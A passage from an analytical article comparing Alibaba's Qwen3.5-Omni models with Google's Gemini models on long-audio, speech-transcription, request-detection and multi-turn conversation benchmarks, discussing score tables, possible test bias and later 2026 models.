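| Order and timing of events | 41.0 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 45.5 |
| Finding late or widely separated information | 85.4 | 81.0 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| All questions | 72.1 | 66.8 | 26.6 | 42.1 |

Gemini leads on all four tasks for speech, and Plus leads on all four for other sounds. Gemini answered about 205 more of the speech questions correctly, and Plus answered about 185 more of the others. The overall winner therefore depends on the mix. If s is the share of questions about other sounds, Plus comes out ahead when

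15.4s > 5.3(1 − s)

which means when s is above about 26%. The actual share is 24%, so a slightly different mix would have put Plus in front.

Gemini's poor result on sounds is surprising because Gemini 3.1 Pro was used to build that part of the test, by confirming which sounds were in short video clips. It can evidently recognise many of these sounds in a short clip with the picture, but it seems to have difficulty picking them out of half an hour of audio.

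Gemini is also bad at giving exact times, as it was when dividing songs into sections. It put events in the right order 59.6% of the time but gave a time within three seconds of the correct one only 22.9% of the time. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus did better than Gemini on exact times but worse on order.

Plus scored higher in seven of the 16 languages, including English (66.3% against 62.8%). Its biggest lead was in Chinese (65.9% against 55.8%), and Gemini's was in Indonesian (64.5% against 58.3%). Each language has only about 300 questions, so the standard error is nearly three points, and only the Chinese gap is clearly too large to be chance.

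### Did hour-long audio overwhelm Gemini?

Another test of long audio gave a far more dramatic result. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceGiraffe*, used 123 English and Chinese recordings averaging 55 minutes. They include sports and e-sports commentary, television dramas, news and podcasts. There are 1,500 questions with four options each, and the researchers, who all work at Alibaba, tried three ways of answering them:

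| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes each 30-second clip in writing, then answers from its own descriptions | 75.1 | 66.2 |
| The model describes each clip, then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answers from the descriptions | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| The model hears the whole recording at once | 40.5 | 76.0 |

People scored 70.5%, so Plus beat them when it heard the whole recording, and Gemini beat them when it worked from its own descriptions.

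Gemini's lead with the first method comes from reasoning rather than hearing. GPT-5.2 did equally well with either model's descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions were about equally informative. When Ye and colleagues gave Plus's descriptions to Gemini, it scored 78.3%, which was 12.1 points more than Plus scored with the same descriptions and 3.2 points more than Gemini scored with its own. Plus therefore seems to describe recordings slightly better, while Gemini is much better at working out answers from the text.

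The 78.3% was also the highest score in the study. Someone who can afford both models may get the best results on a long recording by having Plus describe it and Gemini answer the questions.

Gemini's poor results with whole recordings are harder to explain. Ye and colleagues suggest that an hour of audio overwhelms it. But MuLA-Bench also used whole recordings, some three hours long, and Gemini correctly answered 85.4% of the questions there about late or widely separated speech. In VoiceGiraffe, Gemini's score on simple questions about what people said fell from 97.5% with descriptions to 53.0% with the whole recording, even though it only had to choose among four options. Length alone is unlikely to explain such different results in the two tests.

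A technical problem could plausibly explain the drop instead. The recordings may not have reached Gemini intact, or the scoring software may have failed to find the chosen option in its replies. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro's score also fell, from 72.6% to 46.6%, which fits a technical problem affecting Google's models in general. But a weakness shared by the two models would produce the same pattern, and only their replies could settle the question.

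The way the researchers built the test may also have helped Plus. They used an older Qwen model to describe the clips, then Qwen3.5-Omni to summarise each whole recording from the audio. They used a Gemini model to generate the questions from these descriptions and summaries. Events that Qwen3.5-Omni detected were therefore more likely to appear in the questions, although eight people checked the questions and answers against the audio.

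Plus's score of 92.0% on timing questions also looks better than it is. People scored 63.9% on the same questions, and in MuLA-Bench, which gave no answer options, Plus got only about 40% of the questions on order and timing right. Overall, VoiceGiraffe is good evidence that Plus can handle an hour of audio, but weak evidence that Gemini can't.

### Working out what a user wants

People talking to an assistant often leave out part of what they mean, for example by pointing at a product and saying "this one" or referring back to an earlier question. They also say things in front of the assistant that aren't meant for it. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested both problems in *Omni Demand Understanding*, using 2,078 short scenes, some with video and some with audio only. AI tools generated 1,801 of them, and actors performed the other 277.

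The model has to decide whether the user is asking the assistant for anything. If so, it must explain what the user wants, say when the request occurs, transcribe it and describe the speaker. The overall score is a weighted average of these five parts:

| Measure | Weight | With video: Gemini 3.1 Pro | With video: Plus | Audio only: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Audio only: Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a request | 15% | 83.0 | 63.9 | 87.3 | 76.2 |
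| Explaining what the user wants | 60% | 63.4 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| Timing | 10% | 81.9 | 75.7 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Transcription | 10% | 91.3 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| Describing the speaker | 5% | 95.7 | 93.5 | 97.6 | 95.8 |
| Overall | 100% | 72.6 | 69.6 | 75.4 | 74.7 |

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus is slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at explaining what the user wants, the most important part of the test. Gemini still leads overall with video because it is much better at detecting requests. Its 19.1-point lead in detection has a weight of 0.15, so it contributes 2.9 points to Gemini's three-point overall lead.

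The difference is clearest in scenes where nobody is asking the assistant for anything, such as when a voice on television asks a question or one person asks another for help. With video, Plus wrongly detected a request in 73.8% of such scenes and Gemini in 40.6%. With audio only, the rates were 55.3% and 31.7%. At these rates, either model would be irritating in a device that listens all the time.

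Alibaba claims that Qwen3.5-Omni can tell whether a user who starts talking wants to interrupt it. These results are a reason to doubt that claim. They come from tests of a different skill, but both skills depend on separating remarks meant for the assistant from other speech.

Gemini's lead was wider in the more realistic scenes. Among Chinese scenes with video, it led by 3.4 points in those generated by AI and by 8.5 points in those performed by actors. Plus's transcription score fell by ten points in the performed scenes, and its false detections rose to 86.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that background noise and accents may explain some of the models' transcription problems.

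Four core contributors to Qwen3.5-Omni helped write the paper, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Flash graded the explanations of what users wanted. Any bias towards Qwen would therefore mainly affect the scores for those explanations, where Plus has a small lead. It would not explain Gemini's advantage in detecting requests.

Both models often miss the context of a request. In scenes with video, Gemini recovered 82.9% of the important details that users said aloud in their requests, but only 44.7% of those that depended on the picture, other sounds or the earlier conversation. Missing context also affects the quality of the answers. When the researchers told Gemini what the user wanted, or that the user wanted nothing, people preferred the new response in 85.8% of the cases where they had a preference.

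### Conversations with several turns

Alibaba's tests in March revealed little about longer conversations. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), by researchers at Nankai University and Alibaba, covers them in more depth. Its test has 354 conversations, each in the same ten languages. The English versions are recordings of real people, and the others are synthetic speech.

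The model receives a conversation up to a certain point and produces the next reply. The conversations test whether it can use earlier details, keep following instructions, stay consistent and keep up with changes of mind. In one, a speaker asks for five sticks of butter, changes the number to ten, then goes back to five. Each conversation has about four criteria, and a reply succeeds only if it meets all of them. OpenAI's o4-mini graded the replies.

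| Input | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate written transcripts of everything the user said | 63.0 | 40.1 |
| Speech | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Speech, with the model's own transcripts of the user's earlier turns | 60.1 | 39.8 |

Gemini led in all ten languages, with leads from 11 points in Chinese to 19 in Spanish. The average gap was 16.3 points, which is more than four times its standard error even if we count the ten versions of each conversation as one question.

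The researchers identify the Qwen model only as "Qwen3.5 Omni", so it could be Plus or Flash. Recognizing speech wasn't its main problem, since it scored only two points higher with perfect transcripts and trailed Gemini by even more with text than with speech.

Gemini scored 8.6 points lower overall with audio input than with text, and 14.7 points lower in Chinese. It recovered 5.7 of the 8.6 points when the researchers replaced the user's earlier turns with Gemini's own transcripts. Gemini could therefore transcribe many of those turns accurately enough, but made less use of them as audio. A developer building a voice assistant on Gemini could improve it by having Gemini transcribe each turn and keeping the text.

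### Transcription tests by a rival

iFlytek's *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares its own new model with Plus, Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the scores for the older models are identical to those that Alibaba published in March, so iFlytek probably copied them. The useful part is a set of tests on iFlytek's own recordings, from uses such as meetings and voice assistants:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus | Better model |
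|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese speech, error rate | 10.52% | 7.45% | Plus |
| Quiet Chinese speech, error rate | 57.72% | 25.83% | Plus |
| 14 major languages, error rate | 13.37% | 10.86% | Plus |
| 18 other languages, error rate | 12.06% | 18.26% | Gemini |
| Chinese speech into English text, BLEU | 37.35 | 36.12 | Gemini |
| English speech into Chinese text, BLEU | 42.94 | 43.43 | Plus |
| General spoken requests, share of answers with full marks | 58.76% | 65.36% | Plus |
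| Spoken instructions, share of answers with full marks | 69.58% | 70.42% | Plus |

iFlytek has no obvious reason to favour Plus or Gemini over the other, although it may have chosen tests that suit its own model, which made the fewest errors in all four transcription tests in the table.

Plus outperforms Gemini in Chinese, but by less than Alibaba's results suggest. Plus made 29% fewer errors than Gemini on iFlytek's general Chinese recordings, compared with about 60% fewer on the public WenetSpeech recordings. This supports the suspicion that Plus has an extra advantage on public test sets.

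The results for other languages depended on the recordings used. On FLEURS, where people read sentences aloud, Gemini was slightly ahead in the 14 major languages (3.36% against 3.47%), and Plus was ahead in a group of 20 others (6.65% against 8.38%). On iFlytek's own recordings, Plus was ahead in the major languages and Gemini in the second group, which left out Dutch and Tamil because some systems gave anomalous results. Alibaba's language-by-language wins on FLEURS are therefore a poor guide to everyday speech.

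They also depend on which languages one includes. iFlytek published FLEURS averages for another 64 languages, including many that Alibaba had left out, such as Khmer, Wolof and Zulu. Gemini's average error rate in this group was 20.1% and Plus's was 28.7%. Combining all three groups gives an average over 98 languages:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro: (14 × 3.36 + 20 × 8.38 + 64 × 20.09) / 98 ≈ 15.3%
- Plus: (14 × 3.47 + 20 × 6.65 + 64 × 28.66) / 98 ≈ 20.6%

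Plus had a slightly better average across the 60 languages Alibaba selected. Both results can be right, because Gemini performs better in languages with little training data.

English results again depended on the speakers. Gemini made fewer errors on TED talks (8.3% against 11.1%), in line with its lead in Artificial Analysis's English test. Plus made fewer on speechocean762, which contains recordings of non-native speakers (10.4% against 16.6%). On recordings of whispered and normal Mandarin, Plus's error rate was 2.4% and Gemini's was 14.6%.

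### Alibaba's retest of Plus

In September, Alibaba tested Plus again for the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), which introduced its successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. It didn't include Gemini 3.1 Pro, but many of the tests were the same as in March:

| Test | Plus, September | Plus, March | Gemini 3.1 Pro, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 81.9 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| MMAR | 79.8 | 80.0 | 83.7 |
| MMSU | 83.0 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
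| RUL-MuchoMusic | 71.6 | 72.4 | 59.6 |
| VoiceBench | 92.9 | 93.1 | 88.9 |
| WildSpeech-Bench | 75.7 | 75.4 | 76.3 |
| DailyOmni | 85.1 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| WorldSense | 63.9 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| AVUT | 85.9 | 85.0 | 85.6 |
| AV-SpeakerBench | 71.1 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Qualcomm IVD | 65.6 | 68.5 | 66.2 |
| Omni-Cloze | 64.2 | 64.8 | 57.2 |
| FLEURS recognition (WER, lower is better) | 7.2 | 6.55 | 7.32 |
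| FLEURS translation (BLEU) | 32.2 | 32.8 | 32.1 |

On the first six tests, which cover audio understanding and conversation, none of Plus's scores changed by more than 0.8 points. Alibaba's March figures for Plus were therefore not the result of one lucky run.

Small score changes matter more where the models were close. Plus's new score on Qualcomm IVD, the test of spoken questions about a live scene, is below Gemini's score from March. Its new score on AVUT is slightly above Gemini's. Plus would therefore lose one of its three audio-visual wins and gain another.

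Plus's leads on FLEURS nearly disappear. Nearly all of the 215 claimed state-of-the-art results come from FLEURS. If Plus's translation scores all fell by 0.6 points while Gemini's stayed the same, Plus would lose about 20 or more of its 156 translation wins. But Gemini's scores might also have changed in a retest, and the September translation test added Afrikaans.

### Several speakers, long audio and locating sounds

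Alibaba also added many tests in September, with Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash as the main rival. They revealed a serious weakness in Plus, which can't reliably transcribe a conversation and say who spoke each part. The measure here is a version of the word error rate that groups each speaker's words before comparing them with the correct transcript, so giving a remark to the wrong person counts as an error:

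| Recordings of several speakers | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Plus | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliMeeting (Mandarin meetings) | 53.1% | 89.6% | 17.2% |
| AISHELL-4 (Mandarin meetings) | 56.9% | 100.0% | 11.2% |
| MagicData-RAMC (Mandarin conversations) | 33.8% | 97.1% | 14.1% |
| MLC-SLM (English conversations) | 26.6% | 63.9% | 14.2% |

A system that produced no usable transcript would get an error rate of exactly 100%. The Plus model can transcribe Mandarin meetings, since its error rate on the meetings in WenetSpeech was only 4.8% when it didn't have to identify speakers. It probably failed to label the speakers in the required format. On another multi-speaker test, in several languages, its error rate was 50.7%, much closer to Gemini 3.8 Flash's 44.6%.

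On long recordings, Plus is better at transcribing than at answering questions. It had an error rate of 6.9% on a multilingual test of transcribing long audio, compared with 12.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 9.3% for its successor. But it trailed Gemini 3.8 Flash by five points on LongAudioSpan's main accuracy score, which tests reasoning about long audio, and by 12 points on MuLA-Bench.

Identifying when a sound occurs is one of Plus's strengths. It scored 64.2 on SpotSoundBench, which tests this ability, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 39.7. This is consistent with Plus's results on song structure and on exact times in MuLA-Bench.

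Plus did much worse on newer video tests. On Video-MME-v2, the successor to VideoMME, it scored 47.9 to Gemini 3.8 Flash's 71.0. On LVOmniBench, which uses long videos with sound, it scored 53.2 to Gemini's 70.7. On Audio MultiChallenge, the English test that the ten-language conversation test builds on, it scored 57.6 to Gemini 3.8 Flash's 71.9. Plus is therefore fairly weak in long conversations, even if the Nankai and Alibaba researchers used a different Qwen3.5-Omni model.

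### Where do the two companies stand in late 2026?

Both companies have released better models for audio and video since the spring. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash each score about 73% on MuLA-Bench, 12 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the improvement is in areas where the older model was weakest. On questions about sounds other than speech, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 55.3%, compared with 26.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

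Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's average score is more than 25% higher than Plus's across 29 tests of audio reasoning, audio-visual reasoning and tool use. But on the six tests of audio understanding and conversation that Alibaba repeated from March, the new model averages 80.4 and Plus averages 80.8. Its transcription error rate on FLEURS is also higher, at 9.3% compared with 7.2%. The new model is much better than Plus at long recordings, conversations between several people and using tools, but not at the shorter tasks for which Alibaba promoted Plus.

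However, Alibaba estimates that the new model costs over 98% less than Plus for an hour of audio input and over 93% less for an hour of video with sound. The new model can also handle one million tokens at once, about four times as many as Plus.

Alibaba's own comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash gives a similar division of strengths to the one in March:

| Test | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash |
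|---|---|---|
| MuLA-Bench (long recordings) | 73.4 | 72.6 |
| MMAU (speech, sounds and music) | 76.9 | 81.8 |
| MMAR (reasoning about audio) | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| RUL-MuchoMusic (music) | 53.7 | 72.6 |
| VoiceBench (voice assistants) | 92.3 | 91.6 |
| FLEURS recognition (WER, lower is better) | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| AV-SpeakerBench (who is speaking) | 83.9 | 77.2 |
| Video-MME-v2 (video) | 71.0 | 65.0 |
| OmniGAIA (searching for answers) | 78.6 | 74.0 |

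Alibaba's model is still far ahead on music, and Google's is still ahead on video and on research with tools. The biggest change is in long audio, where Alibaba's model has almost caught up with Google's newer model.

Qwen3.5-Omni can also outscore Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on long videos if it is allowed to search through them. On LVOmniBench, it scored 63.3 when given the whole video at once and 73.6 when it could use tools to find and replay the relevant parts. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.7 with or without the tools.

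Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's most impressive gain is harder to interpret. On the test of what users want, it scored 91.6 with audio only and 89.6 with video, up from 74.7 and 69.6 for Plus. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 72.1 and 66.4. Alibaba researchers helped create the test and published it in the same month as the model, so the company may have trained the model on similar scenes. A test by another group would show whether the improvement carries over to ordinary use.

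In the ten-language conversation test, a model listed as Qwen3.8 Omni scored 60.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 50.0. On Audio MultiChallenge in English, the two companies' models were nearly tied, at 71.5 and 71.9. The ten-language test requires a reply to meet every criterion, which may partly explain the different results.

Alibaba also has newer systems dedicated to transcription. According to the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report*, Alibaba's October recogniser can both transcribe speech and label the speakers, a task at which Plus failed. It had the lowest error rate on four of seven Chinese and English test sets, and another recogniser, Fun-ASR-Flash, had the lowest on the other three.

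Alibaba has now published measured delays for live conversation instead of theoretical ones. The real-time version of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash took about one second to start speaking after a spoken request, and 1.2 to 1.4 seconds when the request included video. These figures include network delay but not the time needed to detect that the user has finished speaking.
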